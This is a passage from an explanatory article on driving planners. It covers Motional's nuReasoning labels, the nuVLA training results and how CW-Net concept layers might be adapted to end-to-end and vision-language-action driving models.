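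The clips have three kinds of written label. Spatial labels describe where things are and how they move. Decision labels name what the car did and why. Counterfactual labels rate other actions it could have taken as safe, suboptimal or unsafe. For a stop beside a cone, the spatial label might give the distance to the cone, the decision label might read "stop because the cone blocks the lane", and the counterfactual label might rate driving on as unsafe.

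Google's Gemini models drafted the labels and experts checked them. Before corrections, the experts agreed with 84.69 per cent of the decision labels and 76.11 per cent of the counterfactual ones. The model that drafted the decision labels was given the car's future path. If the path showed that the car stopped, the model had to find a reason in the scene, and a visible cone is an obvious choice. Huang and colleagues describe the labels as explanations of observed decisions, not as a record of what the driver intended.

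They used the labels to train nuVLA, a model that goes from eight camera views to a five-second path. Its planning score is

$$\text{NPS} = s_{\text{NC}}\, s_{\text{DA}}\,(0.3\, s_{\text{EP}} + 0.2\, s_{\text{Comf}} + 0.5\, s_{\text{HL}})$$

The first two factors penalise at-fault collisions and leaving the drivable area. The bracket rewards progress, comfort and similarity to the recorded path, so a model that stopped smoothly where the recorded car drove past a cone would still lose most of its points. Training on paths alone gave a score of 64.98 out of 100. Adding all three kinds of label raised it to 73.09 and cut the average distance to the recorded path from 1.94 to 1.56 metres. These are open-loop results, so they don't show how nuVLA would recover from its own mistakes.

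nuVLA wrote no text while it earned that score. When Huang and colleagues trained a variant that wrote out its decision and reasoning first and then planned from them, it scored 70.23, against 70.91 for the comparable silent version, and took 1.7 seconds per plan instead of 0.2. The written reasons were useful as teaching material and useless at the wheel. This also affects how to read Alpamayo-R1's gains over a version without reasoning. Better driving after training on explanations doesn't show that the explanations steer the car.

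The nuReasoning dataset shows that Motional is investing in models that learn from cameras and language, but not that it has given up scoring. Its 2025 TreeIRL planner still ranks trajectories with a learned reward. The dataset is also consistent with Tomov's doubts about written explanations, because nuVLA's text never reaches a driver.

### Fitting CW-Net to other kinds of planner

The CW-Net team expects that its method could also work with end-to-end systems, which use one network to turn sensor data into a path, and with vision-language-action models (VLAs). How much work this takes depends on what the last part of the system does.

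It is easiest where the system still compares candidates. *VLA-R* (2025) describes an end-to-end design that encodes the scene and each possible action separately, then picks the action whose embedding is most similar to the scene's:

$$a = \underset{A}{\arg\max}\; \text{sim}\big(f_{\text{query}}(s), f_{\text{action}}(A)\big)$$

CW-Net would replace the similarity function. A concept layer would take both embeddings and produce concept scores for each action, and a new reward layer would rank the actions by those scores. The encoders could stay frozen, as in Motional's planner. An engineer could still look up how "drive past the cone" scored and why another action ranked higher.

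Other systems, like the networks in the racing game and *Driving Through the Concept Gridlock*, output the controls directly, so the new last layer computes an action, rather than a ranking, from the concept scores. This was easier in the racing game because three concepts had to determine only three controls.

Alpamayo-R1's decoder has to produce 128 numbers. Suppose engineers replaced its connection to the images and text with ten concept scores. A stopped vehicle 10 metres ahead and one 40 metres ahead might both score 80 per cent for "approaching stopped vehicle". If all the other scores matched too, the decoder would receive the same input and brake identically in both scenes. It would need the distance to drive well, so joint training would push the concept score to encode the distance as well, which is leakage. Motional's planner has less of this problem because its generator supplies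 the shape of every path and the concepts are only used to choose among them.

Engineers could let the decoder keep its view of the road and add the concepts as an extra input. The car would then drive sensibly, but its decisions would no longer be guaranteed to depend on the concepts, since the decoder could stop for the cone without using any of them. Alpamayo-R1's written reasons have the same limitation today.

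A more promising option is to use the decoder to generate trajectories. It starts from random numbers, so running it 50 times can give up to 50 different trajectories. Engineers could add an encoder that combines each trajectory with the scene, then use CW-Net's two layers to choose the best. This would allow candidates to be compared again, but it would take more computing and require training the new encoder. The concepts still couldn't explain a stop if the car stopped in all 50 trajectories.

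Any of these versions would need concept labels for camera scenes. nuReasoning has decision labels for 57,000 moments, far fewer than the 500,000 and 3 million scenes in the 2024 preprint's collections, though they come from rarer and more varied situations. Training would also need a new target. If the original system scores candidates, the copy can be trained to match its first choice, but if it generates a single path, training would need a measure of how far the copy may stray from that path. An average error of half a metre could be harmless on an open road but could make the car hit a cone.
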